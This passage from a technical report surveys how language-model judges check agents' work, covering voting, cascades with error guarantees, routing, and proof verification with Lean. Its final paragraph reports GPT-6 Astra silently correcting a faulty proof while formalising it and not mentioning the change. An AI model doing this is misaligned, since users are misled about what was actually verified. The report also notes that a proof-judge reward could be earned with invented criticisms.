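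The exact losses are uncertain because only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were unmet. A fifth of the cases would contain about 29 of these, so a few verdicts can move balanced accuracy by several points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four, which is hard to explain except by chance. But the overall drop is too large and too consistent to be noise. Peng and colleagues suggest that coding suffers more because the evidence for each criterion is scattered over a long record of commands, edits and failed attempts.

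*Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller loss with many more criteria per call. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, published the experiment on its blog with the legal AI company Harvey. An agent completed 40 legal tasks with 2,348 criteria, an average of 59 per task. Judges checked the criteria either one by one or all together. Checking them together cost about a tenth as much with the same model.

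The experiment has no human labels and treats as correct the verdicts Claude Opus 4.7 gave when checking one criterion at a time. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 10.7% of the criteria that Opus failed when it checked them one at a time, and 15.6% when it checked them together. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% and 34.7%, so a cheap judge can be far too lenient with either method. The companies rewrote DeepSeek's prompt so that it split each criterion into a checklist, which lowered its two rates to 9.5% and 14.2%. They developed the new prompt from DeepSeek's earlier disagreements with Opus, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks.

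### Majority voting and systematic errors

Another way to spend compute is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict on a criterion is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then a majority of k votes (k odd) is correct with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. With p = 0.8, three votes are right 90% of the time and nine votes 98%. With p = 0.3, three votes are right 22% of the time and nine votes only 10%. Voting removes errors that come and go between runs, and it makes errors that the judge usually repeats even more certain.

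Peng and colleagues found both effects. Over nine runs on coding records, GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the criteria it usually got wrong, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time. Compared with a single vote, the judge's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

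The other five judges gained between 0.3 and 4.3 points from five votes on coding records, and no judge gained more than 1.2 points on research reports with up to nine votes. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Requiring every vote to be an acceptance would instead make the judge stricter.

For some judges, rewording the prompt made a bigger difference than voting and took no extra compute. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points, while nine votes raised it by 2.9. The same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points, so it needs testing with each judge.

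Taking a majority vote across different models barely improved accuracy, as in Iyengar's tests on competition mathematics. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, a difference well within chance. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated by criticising each other's verdicts, they were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single copy with the same token limit.

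Combining verdicts may help more when the judges are frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding and too lenient on research reports. Peng and colleagues did not test a panel of these three, but a majority vote could correct many errors that only one of them makes.

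### Judges too weak to help

More compute can also make results worse if the judge has too little ability. In *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji et al., 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, answered questions about pictures step by step, proposing three continuations at each step. Three judges, which were copies of the same model with different prompts, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. One checked it against the picture, one checked its logic, and one checked its relevance to the question.

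The simplest method picks the continuation with the highest average score. Sinha and colleagues' own method also takes disagreement into account. It moves each judge's score towards the others by solving

adjusted score = (average adjusted score of the other judges + λ × own score) / (1 + λ)

for all three judges at once. A higher λ keeps a judge closer to its original score. The visual judge has the highest, at 1.5, followed by 1.0 for logic and 0.8 for relevance. The system accepts a continuation if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average.

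Suppose the three judges give scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their average is 0.71, which is high enough, but their average deviation is 0.11, so the system rejects the continuation. It would accept a continuation that all three judges scored 0.7, although the original scores average 0.7 in both cases.

The adjustment raises the average from 0.70 to 0.71 here, although Sinha and colleagues say it leaves the average unchanged. The formula gives the visual judge 40% of the weight in the average, logic 32% and relevance 28%. Some of the method's advantage over simple averaging may therefore come from giving the visual judge more weight rather than from using disagreement.

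With the 7-billion-parameter judges, average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 66.3% without judges to 68.7% with simple averaging and 70.2% with the new method. The new method took 3.8 times as long as answering without judges when the calls ran one after another.

Sinha and colleagues then kept the same agent but used smaller judges. On 3DSRBench, a spatial reasoning test with 2,772 questions, the agent scored 56.1% without checking. With judges of 2 billion parameters, simple averaging lowered this score by 1.65 points, or about 46 questions. The new method lowered it by only 0.44 points, or about 12 questions, which could be chance. Across the six benchmarks and three judge sizes, simple averaging did worse than no checking in 5 of 18 cases.

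A judge with purely random scores would choose at random among the three continuations, which should leave accuracy about the same as the unchecked agent's. A real drop below that level means the judges tended to prefer the wrong continuations. In that case, averaging more scores from the same judges would make them choose wrong continuations more consistently.

Having the 7-billion-parameter model choose among its own complete answers also lowered its average accuracy over the six benchmarks, from 66.3% to 61.2%. Before running more evaluations, an operator can check for this problem by comparing the judge's choices with random choices from the same candidates.

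## A cheap judge first and a strong judge for doubtful cases

In a cascade, a cheap judge checks every answer and decides the clear cases, and a stronger judge checks only the doubtful ones. This uses extra compute only on the doubtful answers, whereas repeating a judge's evaluation uses as much on easy answers as on hard ones. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) described an early cascade of language-model judges, with a statistical guarantee on how often its verdicts agree with people's.

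### Two thresholds on the cheap judge's score

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied cascades in which the cheap judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong judge.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, and the cheap judge sorts them like this:

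| Cheap judge's decision | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 510 | 40 | 550 |
| Defer to the strong judge | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| Reject | 10 | 190 | 200 |

If a cheap verdict costs 1 unit and a strong one costs 20, running the cheap judge on 1,000 outputs and the strong judge on the 250 doubtful ones costs 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 units. Using the strong judge for all 1,000 would cost 20,000.

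The strong judge checks only the 250 deferred answers. If it makes no mistakes, it accepts the 80 correct ones, and the system accepts 630 answers in total, including the 40 wrong ones that the cheap judge accepted. Precision is then about 94%, which is the most that improving the strong judge can achieve.

The 70% saving also applies only to judging. If the agent uses 20 units per answer, the total for the agent and judge per accepted answer falls from 66.7 to 41.3 units, a saving of 38%.

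### Where to put the thresholds

The best thresholds depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose the cheap judge's scores are calibrated, which means that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, and so on for every score. Let L be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, M the cost of rejecting a correct one, and C the cost of a strong verdict. The expected costs for an answer with score w are then

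accept: (1 − w) × L

reject: w × M

ask the strong judge: C

Kiyani and colleagues prove that choosing the cheapest option for each answer leads to two thresholds. In this notation, they are

upper threshold = 1 − C/L

lower threshold = C/M

With C = 20, L = 400 and M = 100, the system should accept outputs that the cheap judge scores above 0.95, reject those it scores below 0.20, and send the rest to the strong judge. If L and M are both 30, the system should never use the strong judge, because deciding on the cheap judge's score alone has an expected cost of at most 15, which is less than C.

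Calibration alone doesn't make a cheap judge useful. If the agent is right 60% of the time, a judge that gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate clear cases from doubtful ones. A cheap judge saves calls to the strong judge when its scores are close to 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

### Adjusting the thresholds while the system runs

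Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that doesn't rely on calibration, called Selective Strong Verification. The operator sets two limits. α is the share of wrong answers that the system may accept without asking the strong judge, and β is the share of correct answers that it may reject without asking. The algorithm then handles each answer as follows:

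1. The cheap judge scores the answer.
2. If the score lies between the thresholds, the strong judge decides.
3. If the score lies outside them, the system usually follows the cheap judge. With a small probability, it audits the answer by asking the strong judge anyway, and follows that verdict.
4. If the strong judge finds the answer wrong, the upper threshold moves. It rises by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it and falls by ηα/q if not. Here η is a step size and q is the probability with which the system consulted the strong judge on this answer, which is 1 for deferred answers.
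5. If the strong judge finds the answer correct, the lower threshold moves. It falls by η(1 − β)/q if the answer scored below it and rises by ηβ/q if not.

The audits are needed to detect wrong answers that the system has accepted. If it audits one answer in ten, each audited answer counts as ten, so the formulas divide by q, the audit rate.

With α = 5%, η = 0.01 and a 10% audit rate, an audit that uncovers a false acceptance raises the upper threshold by 0.095. Each deferred answer that turns out to be wrong lowers it by 0.0005. These changes balance when 5% of the wrong answers, the operator's limit, score above the threshold.

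### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay close to the limits whatever the tasks, the agent and the cheap judge are like. After N wrong answers, the share accepted without a strong verdict is at most α + Δ with probability 1 − δ or more, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

and q is now the lowest audit probability. The same formula applies to β and the number of correct answers.

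With the settings above and δ = 5%, this margin shrinks slowly, from 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers to 3 points after 100,000. A 5% limit therefore guarantees very little at first. The error rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets. With 5% limits on mathematics problems, the system ended up accepting 4.7–5.3% of wrong answers and rejecting 4.3–4.7% of correct ones. But the researchers used different step sizes for different difficulty levels, and an operator may not know the right ones in advance.

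The guarantee covers the average over all cases, not each kind of case. Among 1,000 wrong answers, a 5% limit allows 50 false acceptances. If 100 of the wrong answers are about geometry, all 50 could be among them, and the system would accept half of the wrong geometry answers. The guarantee also assumes the strong judge is always right, so it doesn't cover that judge's own mistakes.

### How much strong checking the cascade saved

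The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and DeepSeek-Chat as the cheap judge, both now old models. For the strong check, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with the reference on mathematics, and a program compared each move with the solution on Sudoku. Because the strong check had access to the correct answer, the results show what a cascade can do with an almost perfect strong judge.

The Sudoku puzzles had a four-by-four grid, and the agent filled in one digit at a time:

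| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Cascade, 1% limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Cascade, 5% limits | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Cascade, 20% limits | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap judge only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% limits, the cascade used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. With 5% limits, it used 61% fewer and still achieved 80% of full strong checking's improvement over the cheap judge.

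The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The cascade solved 60% of them with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer with the strong judge solved 63.5% with 2.8. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of strong checks, as it would if problems were sent to the strong judge at random, so the cheap judge's scores seem to have helped little. The cheap judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one 74% of the time on these problems, compared with 88% on easy ones.

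### Cascades with current models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade with much newer models. The cheap judge was Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. It cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for the strong judge, GPT-6 Astra. The judges picked the better of two responses. This task needs only one threshold, because a confident choice of either response can be accepted without asking the strong judge.

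The researchers fixed the threshold in advance and tried the cascade on 1,610 pairs. The cascade sent 31% of them to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, and was 0.9 points more accurate. Jev's fee is negligible, so the pairs sent to GPT-6 must have cost about 30% more than average to judge. An operator who estimates the saving from the share of pairs deferred will therefore overestimate it.

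The cascade saved less on two new sets of questions about correctness, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy on 570 pairs, but it sent 74% of them to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. The researchers chose the threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs. They estimate that picking the threshold with the best results on about 100 labels carries a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Their more cautious rule, which uses the lower end of a confidence interval, cuts the risk to about 5%.

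A cascade works only if the cheap judge's wrong verdicts have low confidence. Elaborate writing could lead Jev to give wrong verdicts with high confidence. Among its verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse response was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the better response was.

A second judge may not correct these confident errors, because judges share many of their mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three other low-priced judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, about twice as many as independent judges would. A cascade therefore does less harm relative to using the second judge alone, which would have missed most of the same errors. The shared errors also limit what a cascade can gain. On seven of nine datasets, a cascade could match the best ordinary language-model judge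 for less than half its cost. But with low-priced second judges, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data.

### Wrong answers that the cheap judge accepts

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many wrong answers get past a cheap judge. In their cascade, a small agent answers first and a judge checks every answer. If the judge rejects one, a stronger model writes a replacement. They call the share of wrong answers the judge accepts its "blind spot" (1 − TNR). In the worked example, the cheap judge accepts 40 of 400 wrong answers, so its blind spot is 10%.

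GPT-4o-mini judged answers to 300 school mathematics problems by Qwen2.5 agents of different sizes, without seeing the correct answers. Its blind spot, the share of wrong answers it accepted, grew from 12% for the 0.5-billion-parameter agent to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter agent, though it was roughly level across the three largest agents. The increase is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges catch fewer of a strong agent's mistakes.

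As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, wrong labels may explain part of the increase. The software marked 67 of the 32-billion-parameter agent's 300 answers (22%) as wrong, which is surprisingly high for such a model on school problems. If half of the 14-billion-parameter agent's "wrong" answers were correct, and the judge accepted 90% of those, the true blind spot would be 20%.

Rajput and colleagues then compared judges on 200 harder problems from MATH. The 7-billion-parameter agent got 39% of them wrong. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, GPT-5-mini 9% and GPT-4.1 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, and each rejected answer then needed an expensive replacement. They conclude that using a better judge solves the problem of wrong answers being accepted, but also eliminates the savings.

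The reported numbers support the milder conclusion that most of GPT-4.1's replacements were necessary, because the agent was wrong so often. GPT-4.1 rejected about 92 answers, roughly 74 wrong and 18 correct, while a perfect judge would have rejected the 78 wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini avoids many of those replacements only by accepting wrong answers.

These judges also had to accept or reject every answer. In a cascade with two thresholds, some of the wrong answers would score between the two thresholds and go to the strong judge, so the losses would probably be smaller than the measured blind spots.

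An operator who monitors quality with the same judge won't notice the blind spot. In another test on school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts suggested that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong. The true error rate was 14% to 32% over several rounds of retraining the agent, and about 13% for an agent that the researchers left unchanged. The results come from a single training run, but that can't explain such a large gap.

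Random audits can reveal the problem if the auditor is more reliable than the cheap judge. In the worked example, 7.3% of the answers that the cheap judge accepts are wrong. Estimating this share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 650 audits. At an audit rate of 5%, collecting them would take about 24,000 answers and add about 9% to the cost of judging.

### Adaptive routing compared with a fixed choice of judges

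A cascade is a simple kind of router, a program that decides which judges to consult for each answer. *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routers do better than consulting the same judges for every answer. The test used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each problem had one answer from a small agent, which was right 45% or 65% of the time depending on the model, and one from the larger Qwen3-4B, which was right 89% of the time.

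Up to three checks were available. The small agent could rate its own answer, Qwen3-4B could compare the two answers, or Qwen3-4B could rate its own. A small neural network combined the results and picked one of the two answers. The main score was accuracy minus a charge for the checks:

score = accuracy − 0.1 × (checks used / checks available)

The researchers trained 480 routers of six kinds, and none did better than the best fixed choice, which was to run only the comparison on every problem. That single check was about 90% accurate, the same as running all the checks, and used a half or a third of the calls. Older routers from the same project, which combined the checks by different rules, were 4 to 17 points less accurate than always running two checks. The worst of them often accepted the small agent's answer too early.

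The result is weaker evidence against cascades than it seems, because the main score uses the same price for every check, which removes the price advantage of a cheap first check. A cascade that starts with the small agent's self-rating and sometimes adds the comparison needs at least as many calls as the comparison alone.

There was also little room for improvement because Qwen3-4B's answers were already 89.3% correct. All the checks together added only about half a point, and even choosing the best checks for each problem with hindsight would have raised the score by just 1.1 to 1.7 points. The statistical test was not sensitive enough to find such small gains, since it would detect a true gain of 3 points only 44% of the time.

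Hu and colleagues also tried prices that took account of model size and running time. With these prices, the best router appeared to gain up to 3.1 points in some cases, but none of the routers they had selected beforehand showed a reliable gain. An operator can still use their method of comparing a cascade with each of its judges used alone to see whether the routing itself helps.

### Separate error budgets for each stage

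An operator can also limit the damage from blind spots by giving each stage of a cascade its own error budget. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep an expected error rate below a chosen limit.

They count a stage's false acceptances as a share of all answers, including those the stage never accepts. Because at most one stage accepts each answer, the stages' shares add up to the whole system's share. In the worked example, an operator who tolerates false acceptances on 5% of all answers could allow 4% for the cheap judge and 1% for the strong one.

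Each stage then has to pass a test on n new labelled answers, which run through the whole cascade. If the stage accepts m wrong answers, it passes when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the stage's budget

With 1,000 labelled answers, the cheap judge can accept at most 39 wrong ones and still pass, and the strong judge at most 9. The cheap judge in the example accepts 40, so it would fail. A stage with a 1% error limit needs at least 99 labelled answers, because with fewer it would fail even if it made no errors. If either stage fails, the operator can't deploy the cascade and has to use a fallback chosen beforehand.

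The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled answers and future answers must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. A new agent or a new kind of task can break this assumption.
- The operator must fix the budgets and thresholds before looking at the test data, and must not have used those data to choose them. Adjusting a threshold after a failed test and reusing the same data would invalidate the guarantee.
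- Only answers that a stage accepts can count as errors. If every stage rejects an answer and the system delivers a fallback answer, the method counts no error even when that answer is wrong.

False rejections don't count either, so a cascade that rejects everything would pass with enough labelled answers. In the worked example, the budget of 5% of all answers is about 8% of the accepted ones, so precision could be as low as 92% rather than 95%. Like the guarantee for two thresholds, this one is an average, so the error rate could still be high on one kind of task.

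*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that single-stage guarantees of agreement with people no longer hold when a judge chooses among more than two options. Splitting the judgment into two stages restores a valid guarantee for each judge in a cascade.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on models that answer questions, without separate judges. Three models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, answered in turn, and the system accepted the first answer with high enough confidence. The budgets should add up the same way for judges, but the experiments didn't test this.

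The experiments also used very loose budgets. The budget for the main results allowed false acceptances on up to 45% of all questions, and the actual rates were between 17% and 35%. The smallest total budgets that passed were 30–40%, depending on the dataset. On its own, the 9-billion-parameter model was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three datasets. On school mathematics, it answered 86.7% correctly, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

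## Requiring several acceptances or a formal check for mathematical proofs

One faulty step can invalidate a whole proof, and other mathematicians may build on the result before anyone notices. False acceptances therefore do more harm than slow checking, which is usually tolerable. A proof also has no final answer for the judge to compare with its own, so the judge has to read the argument and find the faulty step.

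### Five acceptances in a row

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model both write and judge solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Their procedure is a retry loop with an unusually strict ending:

1. The agent writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
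2. The judge goes through the solution step by step and lists its problems without repairing them. A critical error breaks the logic. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and deletes mistaken objections.
4. The agent revises the solution, and the judge checks it again.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five. It gives up if serious problems keep coming back.

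With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and picked its best one. The pipeline also revised its solutions and could run several times per problem, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge alone. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, ran the pipeline independently on a contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it.

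Huang and Yang did not measure the judge's error rates, but they had the impression that it seldom missed a critical error and sometimes objected to steps a mathematician would find trivial. They expected a few more runs to catch most of the errors it missed, but this would happen only if the judge missed different errors each time.

### How unanimity changes the error rates

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If its checks are independent and a proof must pass k of them, the shares that get through are

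correct proofs accepted = 0.95^k

wrong proofs accepted = 0.30^k

Now suppose instead that one wrong proof in ten contains an error this judge never sees, so that it always accepts the proof. The last column shows what happens if the judge still accepts 30% of wrong proofs in a single check:

| Acceptances required | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent checks | Wrong proofs accepted, one in ten always passes |
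|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.2% | 10% |

In a search where 2% of the proofs are valid, requiring one acceptance gives a precision of 6%. Requiring five raises precision to 87% if the acceptances are independent, but only to 14% if the judge misses some errors every time. Repeated errors limit majority voting in the same way.

The judge might raise mistaken objections to proofs with unseen errors as often as to correct ones. Then only 7.7% of all wrong proofs would pass five checks because of such errors. But the rule would reject correct proofs at the same rate as proofs with unseen errors, so precision could never exceed 17%, however many checks the operator added.

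Requiring unanimous acceptance can take few checks per proof if the system stops at the first rejection. If the checks are independent, a wrong proof takes 1.4 checks on average and a correct one takes 4.5. When only 2% of proofs are valid, the average is 1.5 checks per proof. The rule also rejects 23% of valid proofs, which is a bigger drawback than the extra checks unless the agent can revise and resubmit rejected proofs.

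### Training a judge of proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model specifically to judge proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The judge had to list a proof's problems and predict the score. Its reward during training, provided it used the required format, was

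reward = 1 − |predicted score − mathematician's score|

This reward gives a judge full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaws the judge lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check the first one's criticisms, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

The second check made the criticisms more truthful, raising their average rating from 0.85 to 0.96, but it did not change the accuracy of the predicted scores. The 0.96 may overstate how truthful the criticisms are, because training rewarded the same rating that the meta-verifier measured. Truthful criticisms still matter because the agent uses them to revise its proofs.

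In the last two rounds of training, the two judges replaced the human graders. The first judge wrote several analyses of each new proof, and the second, a meta-verifier, checked any flaws reported in them. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Spot checks showed good agreement with experts, but a proof with an error that neither judge can detect would enter the training data labeled as correct.

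For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and judged the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. In each round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight criticisms, and wrote 512 revised versions. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 checks, a full search would take about half a million checks for one problem.

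Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and part of a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of all fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

A rule that requires many acceptances in a row needs either a judge that rarely rejects correct proofs or a large supply of proofs. If the checks are independent, a judge that accepts 95% of correct proofs per check would pass only 3.8% of them 64 times in a row. With 64 correct proofs, the chance that at least one passes all 64 checks is 91%. But a larger supply also gives the agent more chances to produce a wrong proof whose error the judge can't detect.

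### Aletheia and QED on research problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that applies the loop to research mathematics. Its generator, verifier and reviser each make several calls to Gemini. In Google DeepMind's (2026) diagram, the verifier outputs a correct proof as final, sends one with small faults to the reviser, and returns a critically flawed one to the generator, which starts again. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out.

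Like the other pipelines, Aletheia uses one model in both roles, although Lu and colleagues found that self-checks usually help little. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge seems to help. Feng and colleagues observed that once the model saw only the finished proof, it recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Similarly, when Shao and colleagues asked their agent to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

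Aletheia often returns no solution, which saves experts from reading bad ones. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, it returned 29 solutions with 96% accuracy. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and just over 82% of those answers were correct. Accuracy was lower on the harder material even though Aletheia withheld far more answers.

Some flawed proofs still got through in FirstProof, a test on ten unpublished research problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, and each returned proofs for the same six problems. Experts judged nine of the 12 proofs correct, though they split five to two on one of those nine. Of the other three, one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one misinterpreted the question. At least one version had a correct proof for each problem, so the researchers report six problems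 solved. They used their own expertise to pick the preferred version, which an operator without experts couldn't do.

Aletheia's own verifier approved the critically flawed proof. Gemini 3 Deep Think, prompted to check it line by line, then judged the proof fixable and revised it, but the fatal error remained. The proof assumed that a certain kind of symmetry forces the Euler characteristic to be even, but that inference requires finiteness conditions that the proof did not establish.

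*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this proof to test a judge built on GPT-5.4. The model struggled to disprove the faulty claim because counterexamples were scarce online and absent from its knowledge. Other features of the proof could also distract it, so the researchers removed a second argument and stated one background assumption explicitly before the test. Running the same judge five times would not have supplied a counterexample.

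*QED* (2026), an open-source system, had better results with GPT-5.5 as both agent and judge. It gives the two separate contexts because a shared one had led to circular reasoning, and it makes the agent mark the key original steps so that the judge can check that the proof doesn't skip them. The judge accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts upheld all 17. With so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16% (95% confidence). The judge may also have been too strict, since the number of valid proofs among the other 197 is unknown.

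Long arguments add another risk. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system in which several agents build on a shared collection of intermediate claims reviewed by a separate model. If each accepted claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, and an argument relies on 20 of them, there is only an 82% chance that all 20 are true.

### Lean, a checker without mathematical talent

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small fixed program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. The kernel can't find a proof or suggest a repair, but apart from possible software bugs, it accepts only valid formal proofs and always returns the same result for a given proof.

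Strictness therefore doesn't have to come from capability. The kernel is strict because it applies fixed rules, and Huang and Yang's judge is strict partly because it has to accept a proof five times. An operator who wants fewer false acceptances can change the acceptance rule or the answer format before paying for a larger judge. Capability still matters for errors that a model judge never detects.

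Checking proofs in Lean moves most of the work from the judge to the agent. The kernel rejects a correct argument until someone has spelled out every step, so failing to formalise a valid proof has the same effect as a false rejection. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini found the proof, Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel checked the result.

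Other formal proofs are far longer. *Numina Fuse* (2026) reports about 650,000 lines for the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The final assembly added 592,000 of those lines in 12 days. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 14 million lines, in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun that project in 2024 with a multi-year grant.

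Finding a proof can be cheap by comparison. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten problems cost roughly $2,000. This excludes the cost of formalising each argument in Lean, which the model did afterwards.

A model judge can reduce the number of proofs the agent tries to formalise. In the search where 2% of proofs are valid, choosing proofs at random would mean attempting 50 for each valid one. If the agent formalises only proofs that pass five model checks, it attempts about seven for each valid one, even when a tenth of wrong proofs always pass. The kernel then rejects the wrong proofs that remain, but the operator still loses the 23% of valid proofs that the model judge rejects.

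OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. *New Math from OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI later withdrew three of them, all from a group without Lean proofs. This is some evidence that formal checks catch what other checks miss, though the groups may have differed in other ways too.

### The local smoothing proof

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and become very large there. Roughly, the conjecture is that such extreme focusing can't last long. The models produced the final proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, according to *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна.

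A false acceptance here would have carried over to three other conjectures. Wang (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* that the result implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which implies the restriction conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture. With the Lean proof, mathematicians can rely on all of these without first checking every step of the new argument themselves.

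They do need to check that the formal statement means what they intend. In simplified form, the theorem says that

size of the wave between times 1 and 2 ≤ C × size of the starting wave

where the second size also reflects how rapidly the starting wave varies. The constant C may depend on the number of dimensions and on how one measures size, but it must be the same for every starting wave. If a formal version allowed a different C for each wave, it would be almost trivial, because both sides are finite and some C would always be large enough. The kernel would accept a proof of that empty statement just as readily.

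Lean files can also contain gaps, because a writer can put "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an unproved statement as an axiom. For the Kakeya proof, a script rebuilds the whole library and confirms that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Checking what the formal proof has established

A Lean proof certifies its own formal statement, not a written paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had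 accepted the Lean proof might think the original argument was sound.

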